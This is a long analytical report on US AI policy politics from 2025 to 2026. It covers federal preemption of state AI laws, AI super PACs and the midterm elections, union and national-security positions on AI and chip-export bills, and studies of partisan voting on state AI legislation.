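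These groups could oppose the moratorium without agreeing on what AI laws should say. If it failed, Texas could protect children, Tennessee could protect singers and New York could regulate frontier models. A coalition for a federal AI law would have had to choose among these goals and settle the details, which is much harder.

### Two disputes on the right

Woolf describes a conflict within Trump's movement between technology libertarians and nationalist populists. The libertarians include the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, and Cruz is their ally in the Senate. They expect AI to bring growth and think regulation would let China take the lead. Populists such as Bannon, Greene and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson see the same companies as a rich elite indifferent to ordinary workers and families. The two camps had already fought over visas for skilled foreign workers, which technology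 companies use heavily. A forecaster could therefore have expected Bannon to oppose a favor to those companies, whatever he thought about AI.

The labels are less useful for some individuals. Woolf puts Elon Musk among the technology libertarians, but Musk had supported SB 1047. According to Obsolete's consultant, people were trying to get Musk to comment on the moratorium, and it was unclear whether his help would have been welcome, since he had just fallen out with Trump.

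Libertarians disagreed among themselves about the moratorium. People who want less regulation often also want less power in Washington, and they had to choose between the two. The Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, supported the moratorium, while Rand Paul, one of the best-known libertarians in Congress, opposed it.

Supporters of blocking state AI laws could argue that a few large states were already regulating the whole country. An AI company that sells everywhere usually finds it easiest to follow the strictest state's rules, so people in Texas would live under a law that Californians wrote. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute complained that state bills used 57 definitions of AI. When Obsolete's reporter asked him to name two state laws that a company could not obey at the same time, he did not name any. But sorting out differing definitions still costs money, especially for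 a small company with no legal department.

Federalists could reply that this is a reason for one clear national law, which the moratorium did not provide. Congress had preempted state rules before, on trucking and food labels for instance, but almost never without replacing them. Federalists also had reason to worry about precedent, since if Congress could stop Texas from regulating AI, it could later stop Texas from doing something else. The two sides disagreed about whether California or Congress was the greater danger to liberty, and evidence about AI was unlikely to settle that.

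### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption kept trying after July. When Newsom signed SB 53 in September, the Software & Information Industry Association argued that Congress should create a national framework (Transformer, *The AI midterms have already begun*). By mid-November, Republican leaders were again looking for a way to override state AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House Majority Leader Steve Scalise hoped to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. But that bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and many of the Republicans who had opposed preemption that summer, including DeSantis and Huckabee Sanders, objected again. The final text in December left preemption out.

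Trump acted alone a few days later. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their broadband money, which resembled Cruz's plan. Within days, Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), pointed out that an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Trump also told his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that would leave state child-safety laws alone. That exemption would have addressed the objection that had the widest appeal in the summer.

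The administration had some success without a court ruling. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia introduced a bill on frontier models in 2026. It died in the state Senate after the White House sent a letter calling it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then ousted a state senator, so opposing the White House on AI did not end his career in a very Republican state. In Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's law on high-risk uses of AI, and legislators replaced it in May before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may have hurried them, but they had been trying to rewrite the law for two years.

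The order deterred few people elsewhere. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (June 2026) reported that states were increasingly passing the kind of laws Trump had warned them against. Withholding broadband money is also a weak threat against California or New York, for the same reason it was in 2025.

### Preemption in exchange for federal rules

Outside budget reconciliation, supporters of preemption needed votes from at least seven Democratic senators, so they had to offer something in return. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called it "light on protection", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

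Blackburn's own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, offered more. It included protections for children and copyright, and it incorporated the Kids Online Safety Act, which some Democrats had spent years trying to pass. IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* predicted that this would test Senate Democrats, particularly Richard Blumenthal, that act's co-sponsor, because they might have to explain why they rejected the draft. The draft suggests that Blackburn had opposed the moratorium because of the harm it would have done to children and artists, not because she thought Congress should leave AI to the states. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* described the draft as unlikely to advance in that form.

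Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner before finding Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. On June 4 they released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which combined federal safety rules for frontier developers with a three-year freeze on state regulation of AI development. Obernolte had returned to his February 2025 position that Congress should not preempt state laws without setting federal rules, after supporting a moratorium that would have done so.

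The offer divided groups that had fought the moratorium together. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, favored fixing the draft over rejecting it. It argued that a frontier model had recently caught the government by surprise, and that the government had improvised a response using powers Congress never designed for AI, with no due process for the company. It wanted Congress to fix this as soon as possible and saw the draft as a comprehensive bill on the subject. Another argument for the trade was that a federal law could do more than California's and New York's laws, which cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, an amount that a company worth hundreds of billions would hardly notice.

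Other groups thought preemption was too much to concede. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In Trahan's state, Common Cause Massachusetts, the Disability Law Center and local chapters of Indivisible, a progressive network, urged her to reconsider preemption, partly out of concern about harms from chatbots, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

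Most of these groups wanted stricter rules for frontier developers but disagreed about what would happen without a deal. Those who expected Congress to do nothing for years, and the states to pass only modest laws like SB 53, had good reason to accept a three-year freeze in return for national rules. The freeze had more downside for those who expected states to keep raising their standards, as Illinois did that summer by requiring audits. It would certainly have taken effect, while the federal rules would have depended on enforcement by an administration that had spent a year fighting AI regulation. Because AI was changing so fast, the three years might also have covered the period when new rules mattered most.

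In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose cosponsors include Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. It would require large developers to publish information about their models, manage risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with heavier duties for bigger companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would stop states from adding duties for developers in three areas (transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports) rather than freeze all state rules on AI development. It would leave in place general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, and protections for minors.

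That narrower clause resolved the objections of many groups in the 2025 coalition, such as child-safety advocates, but not of the groups concerned with catastrophe. The three areas it covers are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law. In ARI's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, its president, Brad Carson, welcomed some of the changes but still objected to the preemption clause. ARI also complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation.

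### The rival super PACs

While Congress argued about preemption, companies on both sides were preparing for the November 2026 elections. In August 2025, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, according to Woolf. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. For comparison, Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying that quarter, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent about $1 million each.

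The best known of the new committees was Leading the Future, which had raised more than $50 million by early 2026, according to Transformer. Anthropic paid for much of the response. It gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety rules, as reported in Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*, and the total later reached $40 million. Carson helped to lead that campaign too, so one of the main critics of the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause also had a large election budget behind him. A third set of groups wanted to make donations from the AI industry an embarrassment. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, lists the donors and results:

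| Network | Main donors | Aim | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | One federal law that preempts state laws | Lost three competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million) and some of its staff | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
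| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI-industry money toxic for candidates | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for an open House seat in Manhattan. One of the group's committees ran advertisements attacking him for having worked at Palantir, a data company with immigration-enforcement contracts. That subject was effective with Democratic voters but odd for a group whose donors work in the technology industry. The choice suggests that the group did not expect to win votes by attacking AI regulation. Bores used the attacks to raise money and to present himself as the candidate the industry feared. The race is a poor test of what the group's money achieved, because the Democratic primary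 also included a grandson of John F. Kennedy and a former aide to the retiring congressman. The spending may have mattered more as a warning to other state legislators considering a bill like RAISE.

According to Gage's figures, super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on federal races by November 6. The industry's side spent $27.9 million and its opponents spent $44.4 million. A forecaster relying on the $200 million in pledges would have expected the industry to outspend everyone. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent and said it was planning for 2028.

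### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress, with 256 House seats to 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44 and a few races still undecided, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The law firm found that candidates of both parties had campaigned on jobs lost to AI, children's use of chatbots, and rising electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers. Gage counted 41 local votes on data centers, and residents went against the industry in 40 of them. Opposition to data centers united left and right much as opposition to the moratorium had.

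AI's effect on who won seats in Congress is less clear. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the figure combines two subjects, and people often give several reasons for a vote. Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

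The super PACs' results are also hard to interpret. All but one of the candidates whom the anti-industry groups targeted were running in a year when their party lost more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is difficult to separate from that of the electoral wave. Public First's record is more informative because it backed candidates in both parties with the same money and for the same cause. Its Democrats won in Colorado, Ohio and Pennsylvania, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won the San Francisco seat that Pelosi is leaving. Four of its Republicans lost, including one in Florida who was beaten by Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported. If Public First's spending had decided these races, party should have mattered less.

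Gage lists three competitive races that Leading the Future lost, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, while Hashim considers only the South Carolina Senate race competitive. By either count, the results are unlikely to frighten legislators away from regulating AI. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less, and politicians' beliefs about what the money can do may matter more than its actual effect.

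### Preemption in December 2026

Congress has still not passed a law preempting state AI laws. The executive order and its task force remain, as does a policy statement proposed in July by the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency. The commission argues that federal rules already override state laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no such power. By late November, no court had ruled on either theory in the lawsuits, according to Broadband Breakfast.

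The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption". A federal law can act as a ceiling, which stops states from going further, or as a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws. If Congress required companies to report incidents within 15 days, a ceiling would override New York's 72-hour deadline, while a floor would leave it in place. Comparing whole laws would be harder, because a state might demand faster reports but fewer audits, and someone would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall.

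*Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) says the election upended Republican plans for preemption. Hashim goes further and predicts that in the first few months of 2027 Congress will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. The bill would need some Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Hashim thinks the Republicans' defeat has made both easier to get, because Republicans have less reason to follow Trump and AI companies will want to avoid offending a Democratic Congress.

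Public opinion somewhat helps the case for a regulatory floor. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But a floor would give companies little of the uniformity they have sought since early 2025. Safety groups that rejected the June draft could probably support such a bill, while Republicans who joined the negotiations to get preemption would have less reason to stay.

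## When do labor unions and national-security hawks support AI safety bills?

Unions helped defeat the moratorium, but it threatened almost every state AI law, so their opposition is weak evidence of which laws they want. National-security hawks, who see AI largely as a contest with China, are harder to predict because worry about China can lead someone to support or oppose regulation. For both groups, a forecaster can learn a lot from what a bill regulates and whom it would burden.

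### What unions sponsor and what they only sign

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported at least three AI bills in California in 2024. Two, AB 2602 and AB 1836, restricted digital replicas (AI copies of a performer's voice or likeness). SAG-AFTRA called both a legislative priority, and its chief negotiator called AB 2602 one of its top priorities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024). The third, SB 1047, did nothing specific for performers. The union's letter to Governor Newsom about that bill became public in September, after the legislature had passed it.

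In a letter that drew on its members' experience, SAG-AFTRA wrote that it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses", as *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) reported. AI had been a major sticking point in the 2023 actors' strike, so the union had good reason to distrust the technology. But sending a letter at that stage required very little of the union, and it came too late to change the bill's text.

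SB 1047's sponsors also listed the service workers' union SEIU, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions as supporters. None of these unions sponsored that bill or SB 53 the next year. In July 2025, a California Assembly summary of SB 53's supporters listed several technology advocacy groups but no unions, while the September version mentioned labor. Unions may have backed the bill after July, or staff may have left them out of the short July summary.

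Unions lead on workplace bills but mostly just endorse bills on frontier models. The California Legislature's *SB 947* (2026), an official analysis of a bill on automated firing, lists the labor federation as the bill's source.

### From SB 7 to SB 947

In 2025 the federation's main AI cause was SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act" by state senator Jerry McNerney. It would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. According to BenefitsPRO (2025), McNerney said that companies could already buy more than 550 products for monitoring and managing employees, and that people had lost their jobs because of mistakes by some of these products.

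On October 13, Newsom vetoed SB 7, which unions had worked to pass, two weeks after signing SB 53, which they had only endorsed. He wrote that he shared McNerney's concern but objected to "overly broad restrictions" on employers, in a veto message quoted by Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers.

Two days after the veto, the AFL-CIO, a national federation that includes most large American unions, published its own AI agenda. AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for worker input into how companies develop and use AI, protections through collective bargaining, and penalties large enough to deter employers. The AFL-CIO also described its state task force as fighting for "AI safety policy". The federation seems to have meant mainly the safety of workers, so a forecaster who searched union statements for that phrase would probably overestimate how much unions care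 about frontier models.

In early 2026, labor leaders told Newsom that their support for a presidential run would depend on what he did about AI. He signed seven of the nine bills they wanted (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*), including SB 947, the successor to SB 7. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) also celebrated a ban on AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms, limits on software that infers workers' emotions, and a law against replacing state university faculty with AI. Newsom vetoed two bills meant to protect health-care workers.

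| Bill | What it regulates | Unions' role | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2602 (2024) | Digital replicas of performers | A top priority for SAG-AFTRA | Signed |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | Letters of support | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Safety plans and incident reports for frontier models | Among the supporters | Signed |
| SB 7 (2025) | Automated discipline and firing | Led the campaign | Vetoed |
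| SB 947 (2026) | Automated discipline and firing | Sponsored by the labor federation and the Teamsters | Signed |

Newsom signed seven of the nine bills, but he signed 85% of all bills in 2023–24, and at that rate he would have signed seven or eight of nine average bills. SB 947 is better evidence that the pressure worked, because he had vetoed its predecessor, SB 7, a year earlier and the new bill still affected employers across the state. But SB 947 also seems to be narrower. According to its official summary, it requires employers to notify workers after using an automated system, whereas SB 7 would also have required notice to job applicants. Either the new text or the unions' threat could explain why Newsom changed his mind.

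### Do unions trade support with AI safety groups?

The unions openly offered Newsom political support in exchange for bills. There is much less evidence of a similar arrangement between unions and the groups that campaign on catastrophic risk. The closest example is a 2026 letter, led by the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups, which asked Congress to put workers at the center of federal AI law. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, signed it in May, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

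It signed the letter after the organizers had sent it, much as SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047 after the legislature had passed it. Both groups may have been returning favors, but it is just as likely that they agreed with the request and had no reason to refuse.

Whether an AI bill limits what employers can do to union members predicts where unions will spend money and effort better than it predicts which letters of support they will sign. The bills that California's unions sponsored set such limits. But several large unions also supported SB 1047, rather than taking no position, although it did little for their members.

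Unions might oppose a federal safety bill that sets strict rules for frontier models but overrides state laws like SB 947, because they fought for those state laws and only endorsed the frontier-model rules. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem because it leaves in place state rules for businesses that use AI. A federal bill's preemption clause is therefore worth reading before predicting labor's position.

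Some politicians have promoted labor's agenda as a way to compete with other countries. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, and Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, urged the Trump administration to adopt the AFL-CIO's AI principles, arguing that they would help workers while supporting innovation and American competitiveness (Sen. Mark Kelly's office, *Kelly, Fitzpatrick Lead Bipartisan Letter Backing AFL-CIO AI Principles to Protect Workers*).

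### Two conclusions from the rivalry with China

Nearly everyone in Washington who argues about AI and China agrees that the United States should stay ahead. Some therefore think the government should avoid anything that slows American companies or loses them customers. Others think AI is powerful enough to need controls, especially on who can buy the chips used to train it.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, has argued for selling chips to China, and Khawam (2026) explains the reasoning in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*. If Chinese companies couldn't buy from Nvidia, the largest American maker of AI chips, they would buy from Chinese firms such as Huawei, which could spend the income on catching up. The United States would lose revenue and leverage, since it can threaten to cut off only customers who depend on it. In December 2025, the administration said it would allow sales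 of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China, with a 25% tariff paid to the US Treasury.

Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, has taken the opposite view, including in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He called China's shortage of advanced chips "the central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wants to ban all exports of AI chips to China, arguing that no policy of selling them could be both enforceable and safe.

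Sacks and Pottinger mainly disagree about how quickly Chinese factories could replace American chips. Khawam's figures support Pottinger's view. The administration's January 2026 rule would let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make that year. If China bought them all, it would have about three times as many new chips as it could make alone. But Beijing told companies not to buy an earlier Nvidia chip and to pause orders for the H200. If it did so to protect Huawei, Chinese officials seem to share Sacks's view that imports would hurt their own industry. McGuire thinks they were just bargaining for better terms.

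Sacks's reasoning also supports light regulation at home, and the White House has warned that regulating AI could weaken the country against China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). Hawks who support chip controls can consistently oppose safety tests before release, because an export ban slows China while a test slows an American developer.

### The coalition for chip controls

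The first large test in this Congress was the GAIN AI Act of 2025, led by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. It would have required chipmakers to fill orders from American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other rivals. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, supported it. So did Amazon and Microsoft, according to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025). Both companies buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips, so they stood to gain from having their orders filled first, regardless of their views on China.

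ARI, the AI safety group that later criticized the FRONTIER Act, joined the conservative think tank American Compass in lobbying for the measure. In their letter to the Senate, ARI (2025) called it an "America First pro-innovation, market-based approach". This pitch was quite different from the usual case for AI safety, but it suited the Republicans whose votes the bill needed.

Not every security expert supported the GAIN AI Act. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a security think tank, argued in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* that the act would make American chipmakers less competitive by restricting even older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the measure and that the administration worried it would conflict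 with recent deals to sell chips to China. The Senate passed the act as part of the annual defense bill, but negotiators removed it from the final version after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

Banks and his allies tried again in 2026 with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, had introduced in the House. It would ban exports of the most advanced chips to China and other rivals, and give Congress 30 days to block sales of somewhat weaker ones, as it can with weapons sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which Mast chairs, approved the bill 42–2 in January. American Compass again supported the effort. Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared selling such chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would buy the chips, so it has a commercial reason to oppose the sales in addition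 to its stated fears.

By July, senators planned to put OVERWATCH and two other chip bills into their version of the defense bill, according to an article republished by Sen. Jim Banks's office (2026). One of the others would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling, and the second would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. A forecaster would still have had reason to be cautious, because the GAIN AI Act had got that far a year earlier and did not become law.

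Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that a consensus was developing in Congress for limits on chip exports. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed adding the chip measures to the defense bill. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes his approval as the last one the bills' supporters needed, though Congress has yet to pass the final text.

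The 42–2 vote came ten months before the scandal, so this coalition already existed. The scandal may have weakened the opposition by making it embarrassing to take Nvidia's side. In January, a forecaster could have predicted most of the coalition's members, but not the scandal.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, used national security to argue for regulating American developers. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced on September 29, 2025, would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced AI systems. Developers could not release a system commercially until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, according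 to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, while SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) could appeal to both hawks and unions because it lists risks to national security, civil liberties and "healthy labor and other markets". But by November 2025 Blumenthal was its only cosponsor, according to AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, and by June 2026 the bill had not moved since the day Hawley introduced it. The comparison with OVERWATCH is a little unfair, because Mast could bring his bill to a vote in his own committee, while Hawley's went to the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium. Cruz's position could explain why the bill got no hearing, but it did not stop other Republicans from cosponsoring it.

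This record suggests that hawks support an AI bill if it mainly holds back China and oppose it if it mainly burdens American developers. This pattern fits the broad support for OVERWATCH and the lack of Republican cosponsors for the evaluation bill. Hawley is an exception, since he invoked national security for a bill that would delay American products. When he introduced it, he complained about the unchecked risks of "Big Tech", according to his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). His distrust of those companies, already visible when he opposed the moratorium, would have predicted his position better than his views on China.

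Sacks is a problem for the rule in a different way. He also says he wants the United States to beat China, but he believes export bans help Huawei. To predict his side, a forecaster would have to know which country he thinks a chip ban would hurt, and can't learn that from the text of the bill.

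## Do legislators vote on AI bills along party lines?

Republican Senators Josh Hawley and Ted Cruz took opposite sides on the moratorium. Researchers have to compare many bills to find out how well party predicts a legislator's position on AI in general. Some have counted who introduced each bill, and others have counted who voted for it or which states enacted it. Their answers differ.

### State votes before ChatGPT

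*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers 181 AI bills from 2018 to August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Only 27 became law. Its analysis of how individual legislators voted uses 32 roll calls on final passage, with a total of more than 1,700 votes.

Two people read the bills separately and then settled the doubtful cases together. They classified a bill as consumer protection if it was meant to protect the public from misuse of AI, prevent illegal discrimination or promote equal opportunity. A Colorado bill requiring state agencies to tell the public when they use facial recognition qualified, but a Utah bill setting up a partnership between universities and companies did not. Most of the other bills promoted economic development.

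The study also gave each legislator an ideology score, a number that places them on a left-to-right scale. Researchers calculate such scores mainly from past votes, so legislators who usually vote together get similar scores. Legislators in different states don't vote on the same state bills, so Boris Shor and Nolan McCarty, the political scientists who devised these scores, used a questionnaire answered by candidates across the country to put legislators from different states on the same scale. The scores run from about −3 for the most liberal legislators to 3 for the most conservative. Unlike party labels, they can distinguish a moderate Republican from a very conservative one.

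On consumer-protection bills, a Democrat had a 99.8% chance of voting yes and a Republican 84%. Conservative legislators were less likely to vote yes even after the study accounted for party. On the other bills, neither party nor ideology made a clear difference.

Despite the 16-point gap, most Republicans vote with the Democrats on consumer-protection bills. In a chamber with 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans, all the Democrats and about 34 of the Republicans would vote for such a bill. A forecaster who expected a party-line vote would be wrong about those 34 Republicans.

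Parinandi and colleagues also report that AI votes became more partisan over the period and were more partisan than votes on other subjects by the last year. This finding is less reliable because it depends on a handful of votes a year and because their printed formula for party unity gives a perfect party-line vote the same score as a unanimous one, though that may be a misprint.

In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi called the study "already dated". The study covers a period when no state had tried to regulate frontier models and few legislators had used a chatbot that could hold a conversation.

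### How an AI bill becomes partisan

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied the same period in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, using a survey and four laws. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of just under 2%. No offices from California or Texas responded.

The parties mostly agreed that AI needed attention but disagreed about what the government should do. About 65% of respondents wanted to start regulating right away, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, most of whom wanted something looser. Disagreement also varied by use. In policing, 51% of Democrats thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans, but the parties gave nearly the same answers on driverless cars.

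Only about 43 Democrats responded, so even if they were typical, the 67% could be off by 14 points in either direction. People who answer a survey about AI are also probably more interested in it than their colleagues. The gap over formal regulation is wide enough that it is probably real. Where no difference between the parties appeared, the survey may have been too small to detect one.

The four laws show how legislators reached agreement on a text. In 2019, Idaho's Republican legislature considered a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. The draft required proof that the software was free of bias. After some members disputed that racial bias was a problem, the Republican sponsor dropped this requirement and kept one that opened the software to public inspection. The bill then passed unanimously. The bail industry, which loses business when judges release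 people without bail, also helped the bill.

The opposite happened in Illinois. In 2019, members of both parties supported a bill requiring employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to analyze their video interviews. Two years later, legislators proposed that some employers who screen applicants with AI should report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. A small group of Republicans voted against the bill, although it had no enforcement provisions.

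Colorado passed a law in 2021 against discrimination by insurers' algorithms. Ten insurance associations opposed the bill or asked for major changes, twelve civil-rights and consumer groups supported it, and the vote followed party lines. The next year, the state restricted the use of facial recognition by police and schools. Six academics supported that bill and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the facial-recognition company Clearview AI. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for the facial-recognition bill.

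Jacobson and colleagues conclude that legislators have no party position on a new issue until something reminds them of an old dispute. The reminder may come from how sponsors describe the problem, what remedy they propose, who lobbies, or which policy area the bill seems to belong to. Sponsors can therefore gain votes by associating a bill with a policy area where the parties are not already fighting, a strategy Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". Idaho's sponsor, for example, talked about society's growing tolerance of intrusive technology, a safer subject than bail reform.

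Four cases are too few to tell which of these influences mattered most. Colorado's insurance bill was about racial discrimination, had organized business opponents, and attracted no academic witnesses. Any of these could explain the party-line vote. Strict rules alone don't seem to cause a party-line vote, since the facial-recognition bill imposed real restrictions and still won Republican votes.

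The account fits Virginia's 2025 bill against discrimination by AI, which business groups opposed and mostly Democrats voted for. But the study came out in January 2026, after the vote, so it did not predict this result. A better test will be the study's warning that early agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accept a weak law as a first step and Republicans accept it to avoid a stronger one.

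### Who introduces the bills, and which ones pass

Democrats introduce most state AI bills. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Brookings Institution, counted 260 introduced in the first half of 2025. Democrats introduced 173, Republicans 84, and members of both parties together only three. Republicans hold slightly more than half of all state legislative seats, so the average Democrat introduced about two and a half times as many AI bills as the average Republican.

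Part of that gap exists because New York, which had the most AI bills, has mostly Democratic legislators who introduce unusually many bills on every subject. But the pattern extends beyond New York. A later Brookings study, *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), found the most activity in Democratic-leaning states with young populations and in rich states with Democratic governors.

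Laws look more bipartisan than bills. By Brennen's count, 32% of the AI laws that states enacted in 2025 had sponsors from both parties. Much of the difference comes from counting everyone who signed on to a bill, since only 11% had primary sponsors from both parties. Brennen's count also covers different bills from the count by Dawson and colleagues, who found only 22 that had passed by June 27, 2025, while Brennen found 121 by July 1. Comparisons are therefore safest within one tracker. In Brennen's, the share of laws with sponsors from both parties was nearly unchanged at 31% in the first half of 2026, though the share for primary sponsors alone fell to 7%.

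A bill's subject affects its chances of passing. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) followed 386 bills from 2025 until October of that year. Bills on responsible governance, such as those setting rules for how the state manages AI, passed most often, with 44 of 114 (39%) becoming law. Of the bills on transparency, 15.5% passed, and bills to protect individuals passed least often.

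A low passage rate does not show that the parties disagree. None of the 53 bills on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material in Dawson and colleagues' count had become law by late June 2025, although both parties dislike such material. Some of those bills may have been unnecessary. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that 45 states have extended their laws on child sexual abuse material to images made with AI.

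Hayden wrote that memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, and argues in it that state AI laws show a growing consensus among Americans. The memo covers 276 state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025. Many funded research and education, created commissions, limited how government agencies use AI, or banned harmful deepfakes. Only 33 (12%) specifically regulated the companies and others that develop or use AI, and these came from just 12 states, a few of them Republican. The consensus seems real, but mostly for laws that require little or nothing of AI companies. Hayden also concedes that laws reflect the power of lobbyists as well as the wishes of voters.

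### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or romantic partner, are the main exception. Laws about them do regulate companies, and both parties have passed them. Democratic California and New York acted first, in 2025, after reports of chatbots encouraging teenagers to kill themselves. In 2026, according to Brennen, six states where Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers, and eight where Republicans did, enacted laws on companion chatbots or something similar.

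*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) uses a narrower definition and lists ten states that joined California and New York in passing companion chatbot laws in 2026. Democrats control six of them (Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington), and Republicans control four (Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska). Whether Republican states led therefore depends on the definition, but both lists include states controlled by each party.

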